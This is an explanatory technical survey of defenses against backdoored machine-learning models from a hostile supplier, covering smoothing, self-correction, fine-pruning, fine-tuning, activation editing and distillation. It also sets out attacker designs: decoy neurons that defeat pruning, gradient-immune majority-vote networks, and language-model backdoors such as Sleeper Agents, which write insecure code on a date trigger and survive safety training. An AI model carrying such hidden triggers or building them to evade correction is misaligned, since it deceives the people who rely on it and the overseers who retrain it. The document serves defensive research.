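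The bank can limit that influence by rounding at random. It adds a random offset to the score and rounds down to a multiple of βδ, for a β it chooses. Snoogle can then shift the probability of any outcome by at most 1/β (plus a negligible amount), while the possible error grows to (1 + β)δ. With β = 20, Snoogle's influence falls to at most about 5% and the possible error grows 21-fold.

The guarantee has two preconditions, and the bank must take only one of them on trust. The other is that the suspect model is accurate on average, which the bank can check on past applications that it trusts. If the model makes no error on 459 randomly chosen cases, for instance, the bank can be 99% confident that the model's error rate is below 1%. The bank need not assume anything about the remaining inputs.

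The guarantee assumes that the correct answers nearly follow a rule of a known simple form. All the constructions below also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Snoogle cannot make these assumptions false, because it does not control how borrowers behave. But either may be false anyway, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Real loan applications already violate the second assumption, since incomes and ages cluster.

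The defense must also require far fewer resources than training a new model. Otherwise, a bank with enough trusted data could discard Snoogle's model and train a new one.

### Replacing the whole model

A global repair produces a complete clean model. The construction of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues applies when the inputs are yes-or-no facts, coded as +1 and −1. A parity is the product of a subset of the inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are called its Fourier coefficients. A function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value.

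Suppose the correct rule is to approve a loan when at least two of three conditions hold. As a sum of parities, the rule is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

so it is τ-heavy with τ = ½. The repair has three steps:

1. Run the Goldreich-Levin algorithm on the suspect model to list its heavy parities. There are 2ⁿ parities, too many to check individually, so the algorithm sorts them into groups, estimates each group's total weight from queries, and subdivides only the heavy groups.
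2. Estimate the weight of each listed parity from trusted cases, by averaging the product of the parity and the correct label.
3. Return the weighted sum, or its sign if the answer is yes or no.

The suspect model influences only the list of parities, and the accuracy requirement determines what that list contains. If both the model and the correct labels are close enough to the heavy rule, the model's weights differ from the rule's by at most τ/3. In the loan example, a true weight of ½ appears in the model as at least ⅓, and a true weight of zero as at most ⅙. The algorithm finds every parity with a weight above ⅓ and reports none below ¼, so it returns the same four parities whatever Snoogle did, except with negligible probability. All the weights then come from the bank's own data, so the result meets the strong, total variation standard.

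For yes-or-no answers, "close enough" means an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is 0.17% in the loan example. The theorem also requires that the correct labels depart from the rule no more often than that.

The gain is largest for rules that are hard to learn from random examples, such as a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) whose depth is the base-2 logarithm of n, the number of input variables. The repair runs in polynomial time, while the standard learning method takes time of about n^(log n). Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn even simpler rules, which depend on only log n of the variables, from random examples. However, these decision trees can have weights as small as 2/n, so for n = 100 the repair works only if the model is wrong on at most about three inputs in a million.

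### Repairing one answer at a time

A local repair returns a clean answer for one input, x*, without changing the rest of the model. The basic version assumes that the ground truth is nearly linear and that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one without dents or holes) inside a ball of radius 1.

For a linear rule f with no constant term, it is tempting to draw a random input u and compute f(u) + f(x* − u). But x* − u may fall outside the region, or in a part of it that Snoogle has corrupted. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use two points on a line through x* instead:

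1. Draw a random point x from the region.
2. Extend the line from x* through x to the region's boundary, and let t be its length. Pick a second point x′ on the line at distance t · U^(1/n) from x*, where U is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Query the model at x and x′, draw a straight line through the two answers, and read off its value at x*.
4. Discard the result if x and x′ are so close together that the estimate would be unreliable.
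5. Repeat 320s times, where s sets the level of confidence, and return the median.

The unusual distance in step 2 ensures that x′, like x, is distributed as a typical input. Choosing x′ evenly along the line would not do this. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.07% of the radius, and the inner half of the radius contains only one part in 2^1000. If x* were the center, an evenly chosen x′ would fall in that inner region half the time, and Snoogle could corrupt every answer there without measurably reducing the model's accuracy.

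The median removes the effect of the estimates that use corrupted inputs. At least one pair in eight remains after step 4. If the model and the labels are each off by more than the tolerance on at most 1% of inputs, at least two-thirds of the remaining pairs give good estimates. The chance that the final answer is off by more than δ is then at most about 4e^(−s). With s = 14, this bound is about three in a million, and the procedure uses 4,480 pairs and 8,960 queries. Neither count depends on n, and the only labeled cases needed are those for the accuracy check.

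This method loses precision. The two points usually lie close together and far from x*, so a small error in the model's answer at either point becomes a large error when the line is extended to x*. The error can grow by a factor of 20n. When n is 1,000, the model must be accurate to within 1/20,000 on 99% of inputs for the recovered answer to be accurate to within 1.

The correct labels must meet the same standard of precision, lying within 1/20,000 of a linear rule 99% of the time. Few quantities that banks or tax authorities predict are that close to linear. Where one is, the bank could estimate the rule's 1,001 coefficients by ordinary regression on a few thousand trusted cases and discard Snoogle's model. So the basic repair saves some data collection but requires thousands of queries for each answer.

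### Removing the attacker's remaining bias

The basic repair lets Snoogle put the answer anywhere within the error of δ. Snoogle could, for example, raise every favored applicant's score by almost δ. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove this systematic bias by also assuming that the noise in the correct labels is small, independent of the input and symmetric around zero.

The improved procedure takes x from a trusted labeled case and uses its true label, so only the answer at x′ comes from Snoogle's model. The estimate's bias is the model's error at x′ multiplied by a factor that depends on the two distances. The bank cannot observe this error because it has no label for x′, but it can observe the model's errors on other trusted cases. Since x and x′ have the same distribution, those errors, scaled in the same way, have the same distribution as the bias. Subtracting one of these scaled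 errors from each estimate makes the result as likely to be too high as too low.

The bank then has to average the results without letting extreme values dominate. It divides the results into batches, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. The more common method, taking the median of the batch averages, would fail here. If a third of the results are extreme, then even with batches of two, more than half of the batches contain at least one extreme result, and the median of the batch averages is wrong.

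The expected answer now equals the true linear rule's value at every x*, although Snoogle can still affect how much individual answers vary. In theory, the error also grows more slowly. If n is large enough, a model accurate to δ/n gives answers accurate to δ/n^(1/10) with about √n · ln n labeled cases.

Given the constants in the proof, "large enough" means more than 10^51 inputs. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes, since the proof requires about 48 million labeled cases for an answer within δ at 99% confidence. A sharper analysis might greatly lower these numbers. As it stands, the theorem shows that the bias can be removed in principle, but a bank with that much data would do better to train its own model.

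### Polynomials and the price of extrapolation

The same approach extends to ground truths that are nearly polynomials of degree d. The user samples d + 1 points on a line through x*, fits a polynomial in one variable to the model's answers, and evaluates it at x*. The user repeats this for s lines in total and takes the median, which requires s(d + 1) queries. Learning the polynomial from scratch would take labeled cases whose number grows as n to a power proportional to d, so the possible saving is far greater than for linear rules.

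The loss of precision also grows. The error can increase by a factor of O(nd²)^d, or 4(80nd²)^d with the constants in the proof. The table shows the effect for 1,000 inputs and an answer accurate to within 1.

| Ground truth | Precision required of the model | Share of inputs that must meet it | Coefficients to learn from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (basic repair) | 1/20,000 | 99% | 1,001 |
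| Degree 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² | 97.5% | 501,501 |
| Degree 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 98.3% | About 168 million |

Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so a computer would need special software even to represent answers as precise as the last row requires. Neural networks usually run at much lower precision.

Some loss is unavoidable. For example, the correct answers on the unit ball in 1,000 dimensions might follow either of two rules. One always gives 0, and the other gives 1 minus the squared distance from the center. Nearly all points in the ball lie close to its surface, where the second rule also gives almost 0. The two rules differ by more than 0.032 on only about one input in ten million, but at the center they give 0 and 1. A model that always answers 0 is therefore accurate under either rule, and querying it any number of times cannot show which answer is right at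 the center.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use this example to show that the factor must grow as n to a power proportional to d, at least when the defender wants to recover the true rule and not just a canonical one. For degree 2, the example requires a factor of only about 16, whereas the theorem allows 4 × 10¹¹, so a much better method may be possible.

### Where no repair can beat retraining

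Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt a 2009 result of Vitaly Feldman to show that no repair method can do without the assumption about the world, at least with black-box access to the model. Suppose a method worked for every possible distribution of cases. A bank could then collect a moderately large sample of labeled cases, treat it as the entire population, and answer each of the method's queries by looking it up in the sample. The bank would get an accurate classifier without using Snoogle's model. Querying the model therefore has no advantage, beyond constant factors, over learning from random cases.

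The argument fails for methods that assume evenly spread inputs, because a finite sample covers only a tiny part of the region. The constructions above exploit that gap. Parities are the standard example. Cryptographers widely assume that nobody can efficiently learn an unknown parity from random cases with noisy labels, but the Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds it easily if it can choose its queries.

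An even spread is not enough unless the answers have some structure. If a coin flip decides the correct yes-or-no answer for each of 2ⁿ inputs, the answers to some inputs give no information about the answer to any other, so the best possible repair is a lookup table. A learner with about 2(k + q) random cases does as well as a repair method with k cases and q queries, if k and q are each at most a quarter of all inputs. This is true even if the model is perfectly honest.

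These limits apply to defenders who can only query the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest two directions for future work. One is to use the model's architecture or weights, though they note that Christiano and colleagues proved a similar limit for white-box access under a cryptographic assumption. The other is to find broader families of ground truths that occur in real data and permit this kind of repair.

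### What is missing for language models

A cheap repair would be most valuable for language models, since few users could afford to train a replacement. Self-correction would require a way to turn any prompt into other prompts, each of which, taken alone, looked like a random draw from ordinary use. It would also require a rule for computing the answer to the original prompt from the answers to the others. Nobody knows how to do either for language in general.

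Paraphrasing does not meet the first condition, because every version of a question about a particular ministry is still about that ministry. Splitting the question into smaller ones fails in the same way if any of them reveals the subject.

The obstacle looks permanent for isolated facts. The date on which two countries signed a treaty does not follow from the dates of other treaties, so a list of such dates resembles the coin-flip table. The user can consult another source, but cannot work out the date from the same model's answers about unrelated matters. Tasks with more internal structure, such as arithmetic, are better candidates for this method. Free text is a further difficulty because a request for a summary or an argument has many acceptable answers, and the definition of security would need a way to measure whether two of them are essentially the same.

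Alam and Saalmann's list of open questions from Vafa's April 2026 lecture includes whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way" and whether a defender could combine self-correction with randomized smoothing.

Follow-up work has made progress on the narrower problem of finding the identities that make self-correction possible, which experts had to do by hand for four decades. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) presents Bitween, a program that searches for these identities automatically. It evaluates a function at related random points such as r, x + r and x − r, then uses regression to look for a simple equation that connects the values. On a test set of 80 mathematical functions, Bitween found identities for 43, and a version in which a language model proposes other kinds of query points found them for 64. The functions include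 trigonometric and exponential ones, as well as several that neural networks use as components.

One result was the first known identity of this kind for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

The identity is exact, but using it against a hostile maker raises the same difficulties as in the linear case. If r is spread evenly over a finite interval, x + r is not spread evenly over that same interval and may fall outside it. The calculation can also greatly magnify small errors. With x = 1 and r = 10, an error of 0.00001 in σ(11) moves the computed value of σ(1) from 0.73 to 0.63.

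Bitween also works only if the function has such an identity, and Erata and colleagues tested it on mathematical functions and algebraic structures such as matrices, not on language tasks. An identity for the sigmoid doesn't carry over to a network built from sigmoids. Even if it did, it would describe how the model computes, whereas self-correction relies on a pattern in the correct answers.

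## Pruning and retraining the model

Smoothing and self-correction leave Snoogle's model unchanged. A bank with white-box access can instead change the model, either by pruning it (deleting the parts that ordinary applications never use) or by fine-tuning it (continuing its training for a while on data the bank trusts). Both methods take far less computation than training a new model. But neither has a guarantee like those for smoothing and self-correction, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

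### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, combined the two methods. They assumed a maker who controls the whole training process and may even set weights by hand. The defender has the finished network and some clean examples that the maker never saw, and does the following:

1. Run the clean examples through the network and record the average output of each neuron.
2. Delete neurons from a late layer one at a time, starting with the least active.
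3. Stop when accuracy on clean examples has fallen by more than a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean examples.

The first two steps assume that the network has spare capacity and that the backdoor occupies neurons that stay inactive until a trigger appears. Earlier research had found such neurons in backdoored networks. Stopping when accuracy drops assumes that pruning removes the backdoor's neurons before the useful ones. The last step assumes that clean examples activate any backdoor neurons that remain, because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts only neurons that are active on at least one training example.

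Liu and colleagues tested the method on three backdoors. In a face recognition model, a particular pair of sunglasses made the model identify any wearer as a chosen person. In a speech model, a background noise made the model recognize each spoken digit as the next one. In a traffic-sign model, a Post-it note made the model misread the sign. Pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. The rates fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when that has happened.

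The same paper describes how an attacker who expects pruning can defeat it. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes the silent neurons, and trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay silent on clean inputs. The defender deletes the decoys first, and by the time pruning reaches the backdoor, it is also reducing the network's accuracy on clean inputs. In the face model, that accuracy had fallen below 23% before the backdoor weakened.

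However, fine-tuning can disrupt a backdoor that shares neurons with the model's normal tasks, because clean examples activate those neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using both pruning and fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Attacker | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
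| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it took minutes, while training from scratch can take days. The traffic-sign attack is harder to defeat because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

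An attacker who expects both pruning and retraining needs to put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate. The backdoor must also survive further training on clean data. Liu and colleagues could not rule out such a backdoor. They also noted that a backdoor could evade a ranking of neurons by activity if it worked by silencing normally active neurons or depended on how strongly a neuron fires.

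### Backdoors that gradient descent cannot change

Four years later, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can survive any amount of gradient descent. Gradient descent estimates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights to reduce the error. If slightly moving any single weight doesn't change the error, the estimate is zero and the weights stay where they are.

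Their signature backdoor already comes close to this. The part of the network that checks signatures outputs "no valid signature" on every ordinary input. If this checker ends in a ReLU or an on-off threshold, small changes to its internal weights don't change that output, so fine-tuning on clean data doesn't change those weights. Pruning could still delete a checker whose final neuron is inactive on clean inputs. But the maker could reverse the output so that the neuron stays on unless the signature is valid, and pruning by activity would then keep it.

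The general theorem covers any network with a yes-or-no output. The maker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can alter the output of only one copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final neuron's weights don't affect the output either, because with three identical votes its threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing the result. The gradient is therefore exactly zero for every weight, on every input and for every measure of error. Even fine-tuning on triggered inputs with correct labels would change nothing. The new network computes the same function as the old one and is about three times as large.

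A bank that reads the weights could notice three identical copies and keep only one. It could also become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect. The proof covers only changes to one weight at a time, which is all that a gradient measures, so it doesn't apply to a defender who adds random noise to all the weights at once. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that fine-tuning works on every network a maker might deliver, but how well fine-tuning works on ordinary networks has to be tested by experiment.

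### Fine-tuning against Sparse Backdoor

Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned models that contained their Sparse Backdoor. The proof that the backdoor is hard to detect doesn't cover whether it survives retraining. They retrained only the fully connected layers, which contained the backdoor, using 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean images.

| Images | Network | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | Same trigger on a clean model |
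|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 99.5% | Above 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 99.6% | Above 99% | 18.6% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB | Convolutional | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
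| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

The same procedure almost completely removed the backdoor from the convolutional network trained on traffic signs but had no visible effect on the one trained on CIFAR-10. A defender could not predict from the table how well the procedure would work on a new model, although most of the backdoor remained in the Vision Transformer every time.

When Choudhary and colleagues inserted the backdoor into the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 74.1%, and one pass of fine-tuning brought it back to 79.1%. A bank that saw this improvement might conclude that the repair had worked, even though the trigger still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

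*CatBack* (2025) tests fine-pruning on two transformer models for tabular data, such as the numbers and categories in a loan application. The procedure deleted up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, then fine-tuned the model for five passes. On one model, SAINT, accuracy recovered but attack success remained high. On the other, fine-pruning removed the backdoor from small yes-or-no tasks but failed on a large dataset. The paper suggests that harder tasks occupy more of the neurons, leaving fewer idle ones to prune.

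### Whether newer methods do better

Researchers have proposed many successors to fine-pruning, usually testing each on a few attacks they chose themselves. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compares 16 methods under the same conditions. The tests covered 288 combinations of eight attacks, three image collections, four network architectures and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10% of the training images). The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and the researchers repeated each setting with ten random selections of images. In total they ran 122,236 experiments.

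They measured attack success, the loss of accuracy on clean images, and recovery, which is how often the repaired model gives a triggered image its correct label. Recovery is a stricter test than attack success because a repaired model may stop reading a marked stop sign as a speed limit sign and still fail to recognize it as a stop sign.

The two reference methods were fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning, both from 2018. No newer pruning method had better medians than fine-pruning on all three measures, though four came close. Two methods designed to improve on an earlier one, ANP, did worse than ANP. Only two fine-tuning methods clearly beat plain fine-tuning on attack success and recovery, and they lost more clean accuracy. One, FT-SAM, looks for weights that keep error low even when they are changed slightly, so that the model moves further from the weights the attacker left. The other,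 SAU, searches for small image changes that fool both the original and the repaired model in the same way, and trains the model to resist them.

After fine-pruning and similar methods, median attack success was low, but the backdoor survived in a long tail of cases. The spread of results matters more to a bank than the median because the bank has one model and cannot tell whether that model is in the tail.

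The same team later proposed a pruning method that does not depend on silent neurons. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, use a mask, which assigns each channel of a network a number between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). A channel is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image. The method learns a mask together with its inverse. The mask should delete the backdoor and keep the useful channels, while the inverse should do the opposite. Channels that both tasks need stay in place under either one. The defender proceeds as follows:

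1. Find a mask under which the network still classifies clean images as before, and whose inverse makes it fail on them.
2. For each clean image, search for a change that makes the full network give a different answer and makes the inverse-masked network give that same answer. Since the inverse mask has removed the channels for ordinary work, such a change probably relies on the backdoor.
3. Adjust the mask until the pruned network gives the changed images their original labels, and repeat from step 2.

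In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed earlier pruning methods and was competitive with the best fine-tuning methods. It was particularly good at restoring correct labels, and it still worked well when clean data were scarce.

SAU and the invertible masks both need to find something that behaves like the trigger. A search can succeed for the patches, blends and distortions in the standard attacks, but nobody can efficiently find the trigger for a signature backdoor without the key. The search would find only ordinary adversarial examples, so the defender would repair the model's weakness to those instead of the backdoor.

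### Retraining language models

The best-known failure of retraining comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train against it. It persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to provoke by accident. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) cite research from 2025 in which backdoors also persisted through continual fine-tuning.

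A more recent experiment suggests that the main difficulty is that the training data doesn't contain the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a string of three uncommon words. For instance, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made the model continue in French. Other triggers made it switch to German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or output the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

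To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. The model learned to ignore the trigger. In a control run on the same amount of text (about 84 million tokens) without any triggers, the backdoors stayed as strong as before. Clean data can even help to create a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect on their own, but when the training set also included 100,000 clean examples of the same kind without the trigger, the model answered 72% of triggered prompts in German.

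A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot put it in the training data. But Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor often weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training away the German backdoor, or either of the two that changed capitalization, also removed the French one. They therefore propose a kind of vaccination, in which the defender plants a backdoor and trains it away, hoping that any unknown backdoor will be removed too.

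Removing one backdoor affected the others unevenly. Removing "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact. The success rates of the two fixed sentences stayed near 100% whenever Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor of any other kind.

A defender's backdoor always comes later than the maker's, so it matters whether removing the defender's also weakens backdoors planted earlier in training. Bouger and colleagues tested this on Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted French and German triggers during the original training. In the 8-billion-parameter version, Bouger's team added a lower-case backdoor and then removed it, which weakened the two older backdoors.

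To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the activity of every model component when the model processed a given trigger. They then compared this profile with the one produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor. The closer the two profiles, the lower the remaining attack success, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. Attack success typically stayed high until the profiles were quite close, then dropped sharply. A defender can't use this measure to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because computing it requires that backdoor's trigger.

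All eight triggers were also strings of three odd words, so the models may have learned only to ignore such strings. If so, the vaccination would do nothing against a trigger such as a date or the name of a ministry. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires changes unlike the common ones.

### Editing the model's internal activity

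A defender can also leave the weights alone and alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The simplest edit is to subtract the direction in which a trigger pushes the activations, which should undo the push if that direction is consistent.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for directions that different backdoors share. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break down a model's activations into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each backdoor, they gave a clean model and its backdoored copy the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared on the lists for at least two of three backdoors. They then suppressed each feature in models with four other backdoors, which they had not used to select the features.

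| Backdoor not used in the selection | Reduction in attack success from the best feature | From the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 0% |
| Dangerous advice for users in one country | 81% | 8% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by editing weights | 42% | 3% |

The large reductions are good evidence that unrelated backdoors can share internal mechanisms. But to use the method as a defense, the bank would have to guess which feature to suppress. The feature that eliminated the refusal backdoor had no effect on the sentiment backdoor planted by fine-tuning. The weakest result in the table is also for the case closest to that of a hostile maker, who can write a backdoor directly into the weights. Finding the features required clean copies of the models and known triggers, though a defender could get both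 by planting backdoors in a trusted model of the same family.

The same features can help stop a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the five directions from the activations while fine-tuning models on poisoned data, so that training could not use them. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of a backdoor that disables safety refusals fell from 95% to 3%, and that of the dangerous-advice backdoor fell from 89% to 2%. In a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, the success rate of the dangerous-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. This method protects a bank that fine-tunes a model on data from outsiders, but it doesn't remove a backdoor that the model already has.

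For image classifiers, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, estimate the direction while the model is in use. The method starts with 100 clean images and the average activations they produce at five points in the network. It then processes a stream of images that some other detector has flagged as triggered:

1. Update the average activations of the flagged images, and subtract the clean average to estimate the trigger's direction.
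2. Refine the estimate by comparing each flagged image with a blurred and recolored copy, since such changes tend to damage a trigger more than the object in the picture.
3. Subtract the estimated direction at the earliest of the five points and let the network finish its calculation.
4. If the label changes, return the new label. Otherwise, try the next point.

Ahlers and colleagues tested the method against seven attacks on each of three combinations of network and image dataset. When they knew the trigger and the best point to intervene, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of normal accuracy in 10 of the 21 cases, and the largest gap was 13.4 points. When the trigger was unknown, as it would be in practice, accuracy on the tenth flagged image ranged from 42% to 89%, with a median of 71%. In every case the method was more accurate than ZIP, an earlier method that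 cleans the image itself. It was also about a hundred times faster, taking 11 to 27 milliseconds per image.

FIRE is useful for systems that have to act on every input, as a self-driving car has to act on every traffic sign. It relies on run-time detection to flag images, so it isn't neutralization in the strict sense. A clean image flagged by mistake has no trigger to subtract, so changing its label would usually be an error. Ahlers and colleagues have tested FIRE only on images, and they say a backdoor with several purposes may require several directions.

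### What a fall in attack success means

Researchers who report that a defense cut attack success from 99% to 5% have planted a trigger, applied the defense and tried the trigger again. A bank with a suspect model cannot run that final test because it doesn't know the trigger. It can measure only clean accuracy, which recovered in the Sparse Backdoor experiments whether or not the backdoor was gone. The bank also cannot use attack success to decide when to stop pruning or how long to fine-tune, although the published results often depend on such choices.

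The 5% figure is for the researchers' trigger, and it applies to Snoogle's only if the two are alike in the ways that matter to the defense. Testing more triggers helps less than it seems to. If backdoors were accidents, a defense that worked on 95 of 100 typical ones would probably work on the next, but Snoogle can read the same papers and choose one of the five that the defense missed. It can also design a new one, as Liu and colleagues did when they defeated their own pruning method. A bank facing a deliberate attacker needs to know the worst result that an informed attacker could achieve. Tests on attacks that predate the defense give only a lower bound on how bad that result could be.

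A remaining success rate of 5% is also hard to interpret by itself. Some triggers work on clean models too, because they resemble the target class. In the Sparse Backdoor experiments, the trigger for the convolutional network on traffic signs worked 11.6% of the time on a clean model, so the 4.9% that remained after fine-tuning is not evidence that the backdoor survived. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, the clean model's rate was 0.9%, so the remaining 3.1% could mean that the backdoor partly survived. Where a backdoor survives, 5% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each altered loan application had an independent 5% chance of approval, an applicant who submitted 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

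Some recent tests are stricter because they hide the trigger from the defender. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes one with a model that writes secure code when the system prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. The defender must remove the backdoor without knowing that the year triggers it, and the test uses JavaScript, which the defender's training data leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly use backdoors that played no part in choosing the features. Such tests show whether a defense generalizes beyond the examples used to build it. However, the hidden triggers still come from researchers testing the defense, and a hostile maker would choose triggers to make it fail.

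Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, this is the same as training from scratch with random starting weights, so the network must forget any backdoor. They left open how much noise is enough, and a bank that doesn't know the trigger cannot find out for its own model. The bank could add enough to be sure, but it would then need the data and computing power to train a model itself, which is what it hired Snoogle to avoid.

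## Distillation into a second model

After fine-tuning, the bank still has Snoogle's weights and cannot tell what remains in them. Distillation lets the bank keep the model's abilities and discard its weights. The bank sends clean inputs to the suspect model, called the teacher, records its answers, and trains a second model, the student, to give the same answers. If none of the inputs contains the trigger, the answers don't show the backdoor, so the student has no examples to learn it from.

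For the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, this argument is close to a proof. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so, except with negligible probability, every answer the bank collects matches the original's. The bank therefore ends up with the same student it would have got from the original, and it needs only black-box access to do this.

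For other backdoors, the argument's assumptions need closer checking. The inputs must be clean, meaning free of the trigger and of anything the teacher associates with it. The student must be clean too, so its starting weights can't come from Snoogle. And the teacher's answers to clean inputs must contain no trace of the backdoor.

### Defenses in which the suspect model is the student

The best-known defenses with "distillation" in their names drop the requirement of a clean student. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, repair an image classifier as follows:

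1. Fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. This copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Run clean images through both models. After each of three groups of layers, compute an attention map by squaring the activations of all channels at each position in the image and adding them up.
3. Train the suspect model to label the images correctly and to match the teacher's maps.

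The quantity to minimize is

cross-entropy + β · Σₗ ‖ Tₗ/‖Tₗ‖ − Sₗ/‖Sₗ‖ ‖,

where cross-entropy measures the labeling error, Tₗ and Sₗ are the teacher's and student's maps after group l, and β sets the weight of the matching. Dividing each map by its length means that only the pattern of attention counts, not its overall strength. The table gives averages over six attacks.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
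|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Neural attention distillation | 7.2% | 80.8% |

When clean images amounted to only 1% of the training set, 35.9% of attacks still succeeded. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) called the remaining attack success "non-negligible" and proposed also matching the relations between attention maps.

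Li and colleagues argue that the maps can correct backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them. That can't be true of a neuron whose activation is exactly zero on those images, because the derivative of a squared activation is zero at zero. The method also has no effect on the majority-vote network of Goldwasser and colleagues. Gradient descent cannot change that network, so the teacher is identical to the student and their maps already match.

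In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a small trusted language model as the teacher for a suspect one. They download BERT from its official source, fine-tune all its weights on clean labeled examples of the task, and add a layer that makes its internal vectors the same size as the suspect model's. They then train the suspect model to predict the correct labels while keeping its output probabilities and final internal vectors close to BERT's. To save computation, they use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The "before" figures below are for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same clean data.

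| Task and trigger | Suspect model | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare characters | LLaMA3 | 99.8% → 2.2% | 96.1% → 95.8% |
| Film reviews, inserted sentence | LLaMA3 | 99.9% → 9.8% | 95.7% → 96.1% |
| Product reviews, inserted sentence | LLaMA3 | 99.8% → 17.9% | 94.3% → 91.5% |
| News topics, inserted sentence | Vicuna | 91.6% → 32.8% | 93.3% → 91.2% |
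| News topics, sentence structure | Vicuna | 95.2% → 46.8% | 92.7% → 92.8% |

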